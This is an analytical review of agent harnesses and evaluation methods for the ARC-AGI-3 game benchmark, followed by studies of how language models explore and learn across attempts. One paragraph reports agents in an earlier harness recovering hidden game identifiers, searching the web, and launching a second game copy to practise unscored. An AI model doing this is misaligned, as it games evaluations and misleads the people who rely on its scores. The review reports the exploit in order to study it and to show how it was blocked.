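Scores differ by 45 points between the best and worst reasoning settings in the Standard harness, but by only about three in the Provider Adapter harness. One likely reason is that reasoning adds up over the turns if the model can keep it. Suppose a game takes 20 steps of reasoning to work out and a model takes four per turn. If the model keeps its reasoning, it understands the game after five turns. If it loses its reasoning after each turn and writes down nothing useful, it repeats the first four steps every turn. A model that takes all 20 steps in one turn succeeds in both harnesses. The reasoning setting would therefore matter a great deal in the Standard harness and very little in the Provider Adapter harness.

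The scores may also be flat because they are all close to 100%, leaving little room to differ. The cost rises steadily from $17,332 to $23,457 as the setting falls, which suggests that some difference between the settings remains. Scores might differ again on harder games.

The results with reasoning set to "none" complicate OpenAI's explanation. If that setting really turns off hidden reasoning, the harness has little or none to preserve, yet Astra's score still rose from 35.2% to 96.7%. Most of the gain would then have to come from compaction or some other difference in how the harness keeps the conversation. ARC Prize could find out by testing each feature alone.

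The Provider Adapter harness was also cheaper at every setting, partly because it avoided long runs in which the model was stuck. ARC Prize found that it used 49% fewer tokens, the small units of text that models read and write, even in 167 combinations of game and reasoning setting that Astra solved in both harnesses.

### Which setup is fair

ARC Prize argues for the Standard harness on the grounds that every model gets the same minimal interface, with all the information it needs to solve each game, and decides for itself what to write down. It believes a future artificial general intelligence should be able to solve the games under these conditions. OpenAI argues for the other setup on the grounds that its models learn in training to keep their reasoning and customers use them that way, so a test that removes the reasoning would measure a setup that customers don't use.

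The Provider Adapter harness seems fairer in this respect for comparing models with people, because ARC Prize's human testers remembered their own thinking from one move to the next. It would be strange to test a person who forgot everything except a few written notes. The case for the Standard harness is stronger when the aim is to compare companies' models, but an identical interface can still handicap one model more than another. A model that has learned to reason privately and reply briefly is handicapped more than one that writes out its reasoning in its replies.

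With the Standard harness, anyone can read what the model carried forward, such as Astra's notes. The Provider Adapter harness preserves reasoning that ARC Prize cannot read, so a tester cannot check how Astra represented the game between turns.

ARC Prize now plans to report both scores with clear labels. The choice of harness still matters for newer models. Faisal reports that GPT-6.2 Astra reached 100% only with the Provider Adapter harness and scored 70.3% with the Standard one.

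The boundary between model and harness also moves over time. In *ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize cites chain-of-thought prompting, which asks a model to write out intermediate steps before answering. Researchers first did this with software around GPT-3, and OpenAI later developed the idea into its model o1. ARC Prize expects the most general ideas in today's harnesses to become part of commercial models in the same way. Retained reasoning and compaction already come with OpenAI's API, so a buyer probably considers them part of the product.

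### The Duke harness and the question of transfer

ARC Prize bars specially built harnesses from its official leaderboard partly because of an experiment it ran before launch. It hired researchers to build general harnesses while they could see only three of the public games, ls20, ft09 and vc33. It then ran the harnesses on all the public games. Without a harness, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.0% on both bp35 and a variant of tr87. With a harness from Duke University, it scored 97.1% on the tr87 variant but still 0.0% on bp35.

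ARC Prize concludes that the format of the games was not what held models back, because Opus 4.6 could play tr87 almost perfectly through the same interface once it had the right harness. The result supports this conclusion well. ARC Prize also concludes that specially built harnesses are not a useful measure of progress, because success on games their builders have seen does not carry over to unseen ones.

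The two examples do not support the second conclusion as well as ARC Prize suggests. Neither tr87 nor bp35 was among the three games the researchers could see, so the 97.1% on tr87 was a success on an unfamiliar game. Human testers also finished tr87 far more often than bp35, so the harness may have failed on bp35 because the game was too hard for Opus 4.6 with any software. A better test of transfer would compare the average gain on the three known games with the average gain on the other 22.

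There is stronger evidence that some harness designs transfer to hidden games of the same format. The Duck won the first milestone prize of ARC Prize's 2026 competition on private games, and ARC Prize describes it as similar to the Duke harness. But this is little evidence of transfer to tasks outside ARC-AGI-3, which is ARC Prize's larger concern. A team can put much of its own intelligence into a harness by writing long instructions or choosing the right tools, and the score then reflects the team's understanding as well as the model's.

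### PRO-LONG: a complete log and the means to search it

The Duke group later published a simpler design in *PRO-LONG* (Fox, Wang and colleagues, 2026) and tested which parts of it mattered. The design starts from a coding agent, a program that runs a language model in a loop and lets it read files and write and run code. The harness adds only a log of every action, the model's plan for it and the resulting board. It never summarises or deletes anything in the log, which can grow beyond 320,000 lines. The model sees only a small part of the log at a time and searches the rest with text searches or programs it writes.

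On the 25 public games, with a limit of 500 actions per game, the log raised scores by an average of 18 percentage points across GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Fable 5. GPT-5.5 averaged 24.0% without the log and 41.2% with it over five runs of each kind. To find out why, Fox and colleagues gave GPT-5.5 the log and changed the tools it could use:

- With a tool that only reads files, it scored 23.1%.
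- With text search as well, it scored 27.2%.
- With the programming language Python as well, it scored 38.3%.
- With tools for writing and editing files as well, it scored 41.2%.

A complete record was therefore of little use until the model could analyse it with code. The model's own notes mattered much less. When Fox and colleagues deleted all the model's files after every call, the agent's score fell only from 41.2% to 40.7% with the log, but from 24.0% to 19.9% without it. Reducing the amount of text the model could hold at once from 244,000 to 64,000 tokens did not hurt the version with the log.

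The log helped most in games where the current board does not show everything that matters. In m0r0, where the player moves two blocks through a maze at once, GPT-5.5 scored 100% in all five runs with the log and averaged 34.2% without it. It wrote, without being prompted, a program of the game's rules and used it to search for routes of more than 50 actions. In sb26 and cd82, where the board shows most of the puzzle, the agent did well with or without the log. GPT-5.5 could therefore play cd82 well in an ordinary coding agent, although frontier models had stalled on it in ARC Prize's harness.

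In PRO-LONG, the model builds most of the game-specific software. In level 7 of s5i5, Claude Fable 5 wrote a simulator of the game, replayed its logged actions through it, compared the predicted boards with the real ones and corrected a rule. When ARC Prize tested Astra in PRO-LONG, the model wrote maze and combat solvers for tu93. For other games, it built tools that read the board, searched for solutions and kept notes, and in longer runs it produced small software libraries for a single game. The code ran in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, and ARC Prize saw no evidence that Astra tried to break out.

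These results make it harder to divide the credit between model and harness. People supplied the log, the tools and a prompt of about 30 lines, but the model came up with the strategy for each game. Rival harnesses contain much more human guidance, and one has a prompt of about 600 lines that tells the model to write and update a simulator. At the same limit of 500 actions, PRO-LONG came within two to four points of the strongest harnesses for GPT-5.5 and Fable 5, using between a quarter and a sixth of the tokens. Most of the gain over a plain coding agent evidently did not depend on elaborate instructions. People still deserve part of the credit because they decided to give the model a code interpreter.

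### Testing an executable world model piece by piece

An executable world model is an account of a game's rules that the player writes as a working program, so it can try moves in the program before using real actions. Several of the strongest harnesses require the model to keep one. Rodionov (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification*, tested whether this requirement helps. His own earlier harness had combined it with two other ideas, so he built four versions that add the ideas one at a time:

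1. The textual version asks the model to describe the rules in ordinary writing.
2. The executable version also asks for a program of the rules and a planner that uses it.
3. The simplification version also prompts the model at intervals to replace special cases with general rules.
4. The verification version also supplies templates and checking programs. These replay every recorded action in the model's program and compare each predicted frame with the real one, cell by cell.

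All four versions run in Codex with the same access to Python, so the textual version can still write short programs. Rodionov ran each version once on the 25 public games with two models and two reasoning settings. The last row below averages these four combinations.

| Model and reasoning setting | Textual | Executable | Simplification | Verification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high | 34.2% | 33.5% | 30.6% | 39.2% |
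| GPT-5.4, extra high | 40.7% | 44.7% | 53.1% | 53.7% |
| GPT-5.5, high | 58.9% | 51.2% | 58.4% | 65.6% |
| GPT-5.5, extra high | 72.5% | 69.7% | 73.1% | 74.8% |
| Average | 51.5% | 49.8% | 53.8% | 58.3% |

The executable version, which required the model to write a program, did worse than the textual one in three of the four settings, perhaps because writing a simulator took effort away from playing. Simplification helped in three settings and hurt in the weakest one, where the model may not yet have had a stable theory to simplify. The verification version did best in all four settings but used about two to three times as many tokens as the textual version. Some of its advantage may come from the templates, which Rodionov added at the same step as the checks.

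The model and its reasoning setting affected the score more than any of these components did. Averaged over the four versions, the score rose from 34.4% with GPT-5.4 at "high" to 72.5% with GPT-5.5 at "extra high". With the same model and reasoning setting, the versions differed by at most about 14 points.

Some of the smaller gaps may be due to chance, since each version played each game only once per setting. With GPT-5.5 at "extra high", the verification version scored 4.8% on r11l, the game that all ten human testers finished, although it had scored 100% there with a weaker combination of model and setting. One failure like this lowers the average over 25 games by almost four points, more than the verification version's lead in that row.

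Rodionov then tested the textual and verification versions with GPT-5.6 Sol and slightly improved software. At the maximum reasoning setting, the textual version scored 96.0% and the verification version 98.8%. Both finished all 183 levels, including those of bp35, where Opus 4.6 had scored zero in the Duke harness. The textual version used 41% fewer actions than the human baselines added together. Rodionov concludes that the strongest model he tested did not need the three mechanisms to finish the public games efficiently. Verification still helped at the next lower setting, where the verification version finished every level and the textual version left five unfinished.

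### Schema and the near-perfect public scores

Schema, a harness from July 2026, also centres on an executable world model. As Fox and colleagues describe it, Schema replaces the standard tools of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, with twelve custom ones. The model maintains a function that predicts the next board from the current board and an action. One tool checks the function against recorded play, and the system uses the function to search for a winning sequence of actions. Schema's announcement, as quoted in a Hacker News comment by westurner, claims scores of 99% on the public games with Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, and 95.35% with GPT-5.6 Sol.

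These scores are self-reported, and the Claude figure keeps the better of up to two attempts at each game. Suppose a system scores 100% on a game in half of its attempts and 40% in the other half, for an average of 70%. If the developers rerun every 40% once and keep the higher score, the average becomes 85% without any change in the system. Fox and colleagues found that GPT-5.5 averaged 41.2% in PRO-LONG, but 60.1% when they took its best of five attempts at each game. The effect is smaller near the top of the scale. Fable 5 scored 94.6% in single attempts with a limit of 2,000 actions per game, and 97.4% after the group reran some games.

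Schema's runs also had up to 3,000 actions per game. When Fox and colleagues rescored them with a limit of 500, the result fell from 99.0% to 84.4%. ARC Prize's official limit is five times the human baseline on each level, which allows 305 actions on the first level of sk48, where the baseline is 61. In one run, which Rodionov discarded because a computer failure had interrupted the test, the agent took 1,008 actions to finish that level.

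The results for GPT-5.6 Sol on the public games show how much the surrounding conditions can change a score.

| Setup for GPT-5.6 Sol | Score on the 25 public games |
|---|---|
| ARC Prize's harness | 13.3% |
| Retained reasoning and compaction | 38.3% |
| Schema | 95.35% |
| Rodionov's textual version | 96.0% |
| Rodionov's verification version | 98.8% |

The last three setups let the model run code, and their action limits differ from ARC Prize's, so the table compares more than methods of storing memory. Public-set scores are also weak evidence of how the coding agents would do on hidden games, partly because the public games are easier and partly because GPT-5.6 Sol came out after them, so its training data may contain material about them. Rodionov removed the games' names and every mention of ARC from the files the agent could see, but a model could still recognise a game from the board.

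Coding agents can also find information that testers did not mean to give them. Before Rodionov tightened his harness, an agent could recover a game's real identifier, search the web, or start a second copy of the game and practise in it without using scored actions. He found one clear case of an agent getting information it was not meant to have and one apparent case of an agent starting a second copy. The final harness blocks these routes, and none of the results above come from the earlier harness.

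Some developers deliberately let an agent use what it learned in earlier runs. Agno, which makes software for AI agents, states that its runs scoring 100% on the public games were "warm" in this sense. It also gave Gemini 3.7 Flash the knowledge that GPT-5.6 had gathered. This may be a sensible way to build a useful agent, but the resulting score no longer measures how well a player handles an unfamiliar game.

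ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists self-reported public scores of 100% for a system named Tycho and 99.9% for one named Retrodict, both from July 2026. ARC Prize built as much human knowledge as it could into one of its own two entries, the Human Intelligence Harness, which scored 95.3%. Its other entry, OpenClaw, is an existing agent harness that ARC Prize adapted to the games and gave memory and code tools. It scored 5.2%. People's knowledge of the public games can therefore produce a score close to those of the best agents, and readers cannot tell from the score alone which kind of system earned it.

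NVIDIA, the chip company, reports that its agent system AVO raised Claude Opus 5's score from a baseline of 30% to 100%. The baseline matches the model's official score on the semi-private games, so the comparison measures AVO's effect only if AVO played the same games under the same action limit.

Experiments on the public games are still useful for comparing harnesses, as Rodionov and the Duke group did, because every harness is tested on the same games and any contamination affects them all, though perhaps not equally. Astra's 99.9% on the semi-private set is much stronger evidence about unfamiliar games, because ARC Prize ran that test itself on games outsiders could not study, with general-purpose settings and no code tools in the harness.

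## Experiments on exploration

Changing the harness shows how much the software adds to a score, but a score from a single harness still combines several abilities. Suppose three players lose the invented game with four unlabelled keys, and all score zero. One never presses key 4 and so never sees the square change colour, which is a failure to explore. Another presses key 4 but doesn't connect the new colour with the orange outline, which is a failure to model. The third works out every rule, then moves the square up too far and can't bring it down again, which is a failure to plan.

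Action counts don't separate these failures either. A player may use many actions because it tests its ideas thoroughly or because it plans bad routes. *How Many Exposures Does a World Model Need?* (Onoda, Kawano et al., 2026) points out that an agent's total reward mixes model learning with exploration and planning. Researchers therefore remove or fix one ability at a time. They can tell the player the rules, show every player the same record of play, or replace the player's world model with a perfect one, and then see what still goes wrong.

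### Buttons with unknown payoffs

The simplest test of exploration is a bandit, named after the one-armed bandit, or slot machine. The player repeatedly chooses one of several buttons, each of which gives a point with a fixed probability that the player doesn't know. The player sees only the result of the button it pressed. Pressing a button doesn't affect the others, so the player has no routes to plan, and the only world model it needs is an estimate of each button's probability of giving a point.

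Suppose button A gives a point 30% of the time, button B gives a point 70% of the time, and the player has 100 presses. Always pressing B would earn 70 points on average. One player starts with a random button, alternates until a button gives a point, and then stays with that button. About a quarter of the time, A gives the first point, and the player earns only about 30 points without finding out that B is better. This player averages about 60 points. Another player presses each button five times and then stays with the one that gave more points, tossing a coin if they tie. This player picks B about 90% of the time and averages about 64 points, even though the ten test presses earn only five points on average.

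The average for the player who settles early also combines two very different results, with about three runs in four going almost as well as possible and the rest going very badly. A tester who watches only a few runs could easily conclude that settling early works.

*Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?* (Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues, 2024) reports this pattern in GPT-4. The main test had five buttons, of which the best paid 60% of the time and the others 40%. In the plainest version, GPT-4 received a list of its earlier results and answered with a button and no reasoning. In five of ten runs of 100 presses, it never pressed the best button in the second half. A program that always presses the button with the best average so far did the same in 48% of runs. Two standard exploration algorithms, which keep returning to buttons they have tried too rarely to judge, did so in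 1% and 2% of runs.

GPT-4 outscored the two algorithms despite this problem. On a scale where 1 means always pressing the best button and 0 means never pressing it, GPT-4's median run scored 0.63, while the algorithms scored 0.47 and 0.55. When Krishnamurthy and colleagues extended the test to 500 presses, GPT-4 abandoned the best button early in more than 60% of runs and fell well behind the algorithms. The opposite failure occurred in some other versions of the test. When GPT-4 had to give a probability for each button instead of choosing one, it kept pressing all five about equally often and made little use of what it had learned.

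Only one of the tested combinations of model and instructions explored reliably. It gave GPT-4 a hint to balance exploring with using what it knew, a summary of each button's average, and room to reason step by step. In 40 runs of 200 presses, GPT-4 abandoned the best button in 3% of runs with the summary and in 12% with the raw list. The researchers' software produced the summary, so part of the success is due to the harness. The other models, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, did worse. All three models date from 2023, so these results are out of date.

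### Later models and longer reasoning

Later bandit tests showed similar behavior. *Exploration with Foundation Models* (2025) found that models often committed early to a worse option unless instructed to explore. In *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads*, Wang, Ward and Zhang (2026) ran 200 games per condition, each with 100 choices between two options. When both options had equal payoffs, the order of the options led models to persistently prefer one of them. When the payoffs differed, models settled on one option and rarely checked the other again.

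*Failing to Explore* (JafariRaviz, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) used larger search problems with deliberate traps. In one, the player uncovers hidden rewards along the branches of a tree. Some branches start well and then level off, while others start poorly and end much higher. A program a few lines long, which picks its next step at random but favours promising branches, found 94% of the maximum reward in 36 steps, while GPT-5 found 58%. With 60 steps, the program reached 97% and GPT-5 77%.

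GPT-5 ran without extended reasoning in these tests, but extended reasoning might not have helped. GPT-5 mini did worse with it on all three of the researchers' problems, although results for the smaller GPT-5 nano were mixed. The comparison with the program somewhat favours the program, because the same researchers designed both it and the traps. A more convincing result is that the models did better when they split a fixed number of steps among several independent attempts and only the best attempt counted. JafariRaviz and colleagues prove that an ideal player gains nothing from this on their problems, so a fresh start evidently helped models that would otherwise have stayed with an early idea.

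In *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models*, Guiomar, Torre and colleagues (2026) measured how well players gather evidence separately from how well they interpret it. In their game, one of four buttons turns on a red light 90% of the time and the others do so 50% of the time. The player presses buttons for 2 to 15 rounds, with some buttons unavailable in some rounds, and then names the biased one. Presses earn no reward, so they serve only to provide evidence.

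The best possible strategy identifies the right button in 67.8% of games. To find out why a player fell short, the researchers calculated how often perfect reasoning from the player's own presses would have given the right answer. The difference between 67.8% and this figure is the loss from badly chosen presses, and the difference between this figure and the player's actual result is the loss from bad reasoning.

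People lost 1.5 percentage points through their choice of presses and 5.8 through their reasoning about the evidence, leaving a success rate of about 60.5%. Models with extended reasoning had nearly the same success rate, about 59.8%, but on average lost 5.1 points through their choice of presses and 2.9 through their reasoning. Extended reasoning reduced the models' reasoning loss by 10.9 points but their loss from badly chosen presses by only 3.0. Every model chose its presses worse than people did, although for one model the difference could be due to chance.

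A model's written reasoning is not a reliable substitute for such measurements. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) studied models that chose batches of biochemical experiments. Reasoning models mentioned exploration in 92% of their reasoning records, but how strongly a model stated its intention to explore had no correlation with how new or unusual its chosen experiments were. The correlations became positive when the researchers gave models a tool that estimated uncertainty.

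### Exploring first and answering questions later

In a bandit the player already knows what the buttons are for. Warrier, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries*, tested exploration where the rules are unknown. Their test, AutumnBench, has 43 small grid worlds, including imitations of arcade games, simulated plant growth and strategy games such as Nim. The player explores a world for as long as it likes, without a goal or reward, and can reset it at any time. It then takes one of three kinds of test, for a total of 129 tasks:

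- **Prediction:** the player watches a sequence with parts of the picture hidden and chooses the correct missing part from six options.
- **Change detection:** a rule changes during play, and the player has to say when. Late answers earn partial credit, and answers that come too early earn nothing.
- **Planning:** the player has to bring part of the grid into a given arrangement.

The player knows in advance what kind of test to expect, but not the details. Exploration earns no reward, so the player cannot do well by chance while looking for one, as it can in a bandit task.

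The researchers recruited 517 people online and tested five models from 2025: Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash, o3 and a Qwen3 model. People outscored all five models in every world and on every kind of test. The human score is the 80th percentile of 20 attempts at each task, which the researchers chose because some online participants make little effort. If five of the 20 people solve a task, the human score is perfect. On a prediction task, 20 people guessing at random would reach that score about 23% of the time. Each model had only one attempt per task. The gap between an average person and a model is therefore smaller than the published one, though the measure probably doesn't explain all of it.

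Resets and deliberate waiting each made up about 12.5% of the different actions people tried, but together less than 7% for every model. People reset at least once in every world, while Claude never reset in 31 of the 43. After a reset, people tended to repeat much of what they had just done. On a scale from 0 to 1 for how much of the sequence recurs, people scored 0.64 and the models scored between 0.19 and 0.36.

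Resetting a game lets a player run a controlled experiment by repeating a sequence of actions with one change. A player who never resets can't make such a clean comparison. In the game with unlabelled keys, the winning attempt didn't show whether the colour of the square mattered or the game had a hidden limit on presses. A player could reset, take the same short route without pressing key 4, and see whether the blue square now solves the level.

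Warrier and colleagues also found that models often kept to the rules they had learned when the test contradicted them, even after noticing the contradiction. More exploration would not fix this weakness in modelling. The researchers do not claim that the lack of resets caused the low scores, because they only observed the two together. One way to find out would be to give a model the record of a person's exploration and then test it. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) uses a similar design, in which models explore three text-based environments for up to 100 steps without a task. The same small model, Qwen3-4B, then attempts tasks in those environments with and without each explorer's findings, so any difference between explorers comes from what they found. A weak model may fail to use good findings, though, so the design can underrate a good explorer.

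### Telling the player the rules

Experimenters can also give the player what it would otherwise have to learn by exploring and modelling the game. *DiG-bench* (Battleday, Sandbrink and colleagues, 2026) did this with 70 games whose rules and goals are hidden. The games consist of short lines of text, so poor vision can't explain a failure. Unlike ARC-AGI-3, the test doesn't lower the score for extra actions within a limit. Many games also have a creative mode, a separate space for experiments.

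In one game, the player has learned to build a bridge but meets a barrier too wide for it. In creative mode, the player discovers that standing on a certain symbol makes the bridge three times as long. The level can no longer be won by then, so the player lets the remaining steps run out, restarts and carries the symbol to the barrier. None of the experiments in creative mode moves the player towards the goal.

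Gemini 3.1 Pro won 18 of the 70 games without the rules. When the researchers added a short description of each game's rules and win condition, but no advice on strategy, it won 69 and almost stopped using creative mode. The model could therefore plan well enough for nearly every game, and its earlier failures came mostly from not working out the rules. This comparison doesn't show whether the model ran the wrong experiments or misread the results, because the description made both steps unnecessary.

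The strongest model in the original study, Claude Opus 5, won 50 games without the rules. At least one person won each game on a first attempt, which shows that the games can be won but not that they are easy, because the players were mostly puzzle enthusiasts. In *Schema*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) later tested GPT-6 Astra on the 21 public games. In a basic harness, it won 11 games at medium reasoning, 16 at high and 19 at maximum. In the Schema harness, which has an executable world model, it won 19, 20 and 21 at the same settings.

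At medium reasoning, Schema also cut the lives Astra lost from 96 to 34. The model was the same, so the gain probably comes from better use of evidence and better planning. On the hardest games, Battleday and colleagues had found no such gain from giving Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K3 or Opus 5 general-purpose agent software, so code tools alone do not seem to be enough.

### Supplying a perfect world model

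Onoda and colleagues instead improved the world model and left the method of exploration unchanged. They first measured how quickly a program can learn rules from evidence that someone else collected. In 20 of the 25 public ARC-AGI-3 games, they identified 69 recurring rules, such as a tile rotating whatever lands on it. They used 279 recordings of human play and counted each occurrence of a rule as one exposure. Every program sees the same recordings in the same order, so none can gain by exploring better.

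The researchers' own program, WARC, is a small neural network that first trains on recordings of other games. In a new game, it predicts each frame, compares the prediction with the actual frame and adjusts itself. They score only the cells that a rule changes, because copying the previous frame already gets 98.8% of all cells right. WARC learned about four in five rules to 80% accuracy, and half of all rules took about 80 exposures or fewer. Without the adjustments during play, it learned only one in seven.

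WARC sometimes applied a rule too broadly. Once it had learned how an object moves, it predicted that the object would pass through the first wall in its path. A player that relies on such a prediction has to run into a wall before it can correct the rule, however fast it learns.

To test WARC in play, the researchers paired it with a fixed explorer that keeps a map of the screens it has reached and the actions it has tried. WARC predicts the outcome of each untried action, and the explorer chooses the action whose predicted screen is least familiar. For comparison, the researchers also gave the explorer a perfect world model by trying each action in a copy of the game. Each version played every public game ten times, with 1,000 actions per run.

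| Player | Runs that finished level 1 | Runs that finished level 2 | RHAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random actions | 10.4% | 0.0% | 0.05% |
| Explorer alone | 31.6% | 5.6% | 0.15% |
| Explorer with WARC, no learning during play | 34.4% | 4.4% | 0.18% |
| Explorer with WARC, learning during play | 46.0% | 8.4% | 0.46% |
| Explorer with a perfect world model | 61.6% | 26.8% | 1.39% |

The perfect world model raised the share of runs that finished the first level by 16 percentage points over WARC (95% interval 7 to 26), so imperfect prediction considerably hurt the explorer's performance. But in five games the explorer never finished a level even with perfect predictions, so there it was limited by how it chose actions. When an available action would have finished the level immediately, the explorer chose a different one 20% of the time, because it looks for unfamiliar screens and picks at random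 one time in five. It has no information about the goal and looks at most two steps ahead.

This explorer is much simpler than a language model, which can guess a goal and pursue it, so its results are weak evidence of how Astra or Claude would use a perfect world model. Stronger systems can still use a correct one inefficiently. Zeng and colleagues ran Claude Opus 4.8 in Schema without the tools that search for a route. When the model reached level 5 of ls20, its program correctly predicted all 252 transitions in the check, but the model worked out its route by hand and took 233 actions. With the search tools, it took 65. On the ten hardest public games, removing these tools lowered the score from 72.9% to 59.2%.

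### What the small tasks leave out

In a bandit task, the player is given every option and told what counts as success. A player of ARC-AGI-3 may first have to find out where a click does anything, and a player in an unfamiliar workplace may not even have a list of possible actions. Deciding what is worth trying is a large part of exploration, and a test with two or five buttons barely measures it. AutumnBench comes closer, but it has no penalty for exploring, so it cannot show whether a player knows when to stop exploring and start using what it has learned.

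Testing the abilities separately also changes them. Courtis, Li and Sanner (2026) write in *OPINE-World* that a working planner helps a player explore by finding efficient routes to informative situations, so a player that plans badly may look like a poor explorer. The order of the experiments matters too. WARC learned its rules from recordings of people, who may have shown it the right events sooner than its own exploration would have. Onoda and colleagues cover only the first two levels of these games and do not measure goals.

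Nobody appears to have published AutumnBench results for the leading models of 2026, or results for GPT-6 Astra on the bandit tasks. Astra's near-perfect ARC-AGI-3 score under the Provider Adapter harness is a poor guide to how it would do on these tests. ARC-AGI-3's games are deterministic, so pressing a key once shows what it does in that situation, whereas one result in a bandit proves very little and the player has to keep checking. A habit of settling on the first evidence could therefore work well in ARC-AGI-3 and fail in a bandit. This prediction calls for caution, because the 2025 models did better in the 17 of AutumnBench's 43 worlds that involve chance than in the deterministic ones.

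## Experiments on self-reflection and learning across attempts

The exploration experiments mostly follow a player through one attempt. In many games a player that fails can try again, and testers want to know whether the next attempt goes better because the player understood the failure. Researchers use the term self-reflection for three activities that need separate tests:

- In-game notes are what a model writes down during play for its own later turns.
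- A review between attempts is a written account of why an attempt failed, which the harness shows to the player before it tries again.
- Carried-over lessons are conclusions from one game that a player uses in another game or in a changed version of the same one.

In-game notes help a model remember, but a model can take excellent notes without analyzing why it lost. Astra's notes in ARC-AGI-3 recorded positions, controls and plans, and retained reasoning raised scores without requiring the model to review anything. A full record does not guarantee correct recall. *TextQuests* (Phan, Mazeika and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 25 text adventures and showed them the whole history of their play for up to 500 steps. In Zork I, models misremembered the room where they had dropped a matchbook. In Wishbringer, most could not climb back down a cliff, which only required reversing the directions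 they had used to climb up. These results are historical, since the models date from 2025 or earlier.

### Reviewing a failed attempt

The usual method of review between attempts comes from Shinn, Berman and colleagues (2023), in *Reflexion*. It divides the work among a player, an evaluator that scores the attempt, and a reviewer that writes the criticism. All three can be the same language model with different instructions, and nobody retrains it between attempts. In the invented game with four unlabelled keys, one cycle could go like this:

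1. The player explores, then moves the blue square into the orange outline. The grid flashes and the level restarts.
2. The evaluator gives the attempt a score of 0.
3. The reviewer reads the list of eleven presses and the score. It writes that the route was right but the square had the wrong colour, and advises pressing key 4 before entering the outline.
4. The harness adds this advice to the player's instructions.
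5. The player follows the advice and wins the level.

The third step is the hard one, because a score of 0 doesn't show which of the eleven presses mattered. The reviewer could just as easily write that the level has a limit of ten presses. The player would then take the shortest route, six presses with a blue square, and lose again. A good reviewer would compare the two failures and drop the idea of a limit. If the reviewer keeps it, the mistake could affect several attempts, because Reflexion usually stores the last one to three reviews.

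Shinn and colleagues tested the method on ALFWorld, a set of household tasks in text form, such as finding a spatula in a drawer. A version of GPT-3 completed 130 of 134 tasks within 12 attempts. A control group that restarted failed tasks without writing reviews stopped improving after six or seven attempts. On questions based on Wikipedia, a written review added 8 percentage points over simply showing the model its previous attempt. The models tested are now several generations old.

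### Ten rounds of practice in OmniGameArena

Lin and colleagues used a more elaborate version of this method on two of the twelve games they built for OmniGameArena. In LastStand, the player stands on a platform whose tiles turn red and fall away, and the score is the share of the maximum time that the player survives. In SharedFloor, two copies of a model work together to collect, upgrade and deliver parts. Both games paused while waiting for the models' next actions.

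Each model first played five episodes without advice, then ten rounds of five episodes. Between rounds, the same model acted as reviewer. The reviewer could read the records of play, look at screenshots and search the files, but could not play. It had to list the causes of failure and then write up to 1,200 tokens of advice for the player. It could also keep a private notebook. A separate model judged the advice and rejected any that relied on memorising the map or contradicted the list of causes. If a round scored less than half the best score so far, the harness went back to the best advice.

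All four models improved on both games. The table shows their results on LastStand and on three altered versions for which Lin and colleagues gave them the same advice. The changes in the last three columns are relative to the model's score on that version without advice.

| Model | Score without advice | Score in best round | Same rules, new random seed | Several tiles fall at once | Falling tiles follow the player |
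|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 14.7% | 78.8% | +175% | −72% | +6% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 30.8% | 92.8% | −45% | −76% | −21% |
| GPT-5.5 | 41.6% | 95.6% | +57% | +79% | +6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 23.0% | 93.1% | +166% | −36% | +12% |

The advice explains much of this. Claude Opus 4.6's advice was to stand completely still unless its own tile turned red, which works when tiles fall one at a time but fails when a whole cluster drops. GPT-5.5's advice was to move in short bursts and then look again, which suits both versions. GPT-5.5 therefore learned the lesson that carried over best, although it had the smallest relative gain on the original game. The judge had removed advice that relied on memorising the map, but it let through advice that depended on one mechanic.

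In SharedFloor the gains were much smaller. GPT-5.5 went from 36.8% to 38.8% of the target and Gemini from 33.6% to 41.2%, while the two Claude models rose from about 14–15% to just over 20%. The advice was mostly about dividing the work. It raised every model's score on all three altered versions, which kept the rules but moved the workbenches and items.

The best-round figures overstate what the models learned, because Lin and colleagues picked the highest of ten noisy scores. GPT-5.5's scores in SharedFloor varied by about 3.6 percentage points from one episode to the next, so an average of five episodes has a standard error of about 1.6 points. The best of ten such averages would be about 2.5 points above the true value by luck alone, which is more than GPT-5.5 gained. Luck could account for about a third of the other models' gains in SharedFloor, but it cannot explain the gains of more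 than 50 points in LastStand. By the last round, however, the two Claude models had fallen 40 to 52 points below their best scores in that game.

### Ten games with a hidden pattern

In LastStand, the player practises one game and then faces a variant. *LatentGym* (Mittal, Castellani and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models notice for themselves that successive games have something in common. A model plays ten short text games in a row and can see the full history of the earlier ones. In one series, it has to guess a number between 1 and 1,000 and learns after each guess whether the target is higher or lower. The target is always one of the same three numbers, so a player who notices this can try those first, while halving the range each time takes about nine guesses per game.

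Mittal and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash with instructions that either left out the pattern, hinted that there was one or described it. Without a hint, all three models often started each game from scratch. Claude was still halving the full range in the ninth game, even though the same three targets kept recurring. The researchers concede that this may seem reasonable when nobody has mentioned a pattern, but an assistant that uses only the patterns it is told about will not improve with experience.

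Hints helped only partly. Some models looked for a pattern and found the wrong one, and others focused so much on fitting a pattern that they neglected the game. A full description sometimes made results worse, for example when a model kept choosing one button although the best button alternated between two.

These failures are easier to see in the transcripts than in the scores. A correct answer on guess *t* earns 1 − 0.02*t* points, so a player scores 0.98 for a correct first guess and 0.82 for a correct ninth guess. A model that never notices the pattern therefore loses at most 0.16 points per game.

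Mittal and colleagues also separated exploration from exploitation (using what the player already knows). One agent plays the first few games, then a second agent takes over with the full history. If the experimenters change only the first agent, any difference in later scores comes from the evidence it gathered. Changing only the second agent shows how well different agents use the same evidence.

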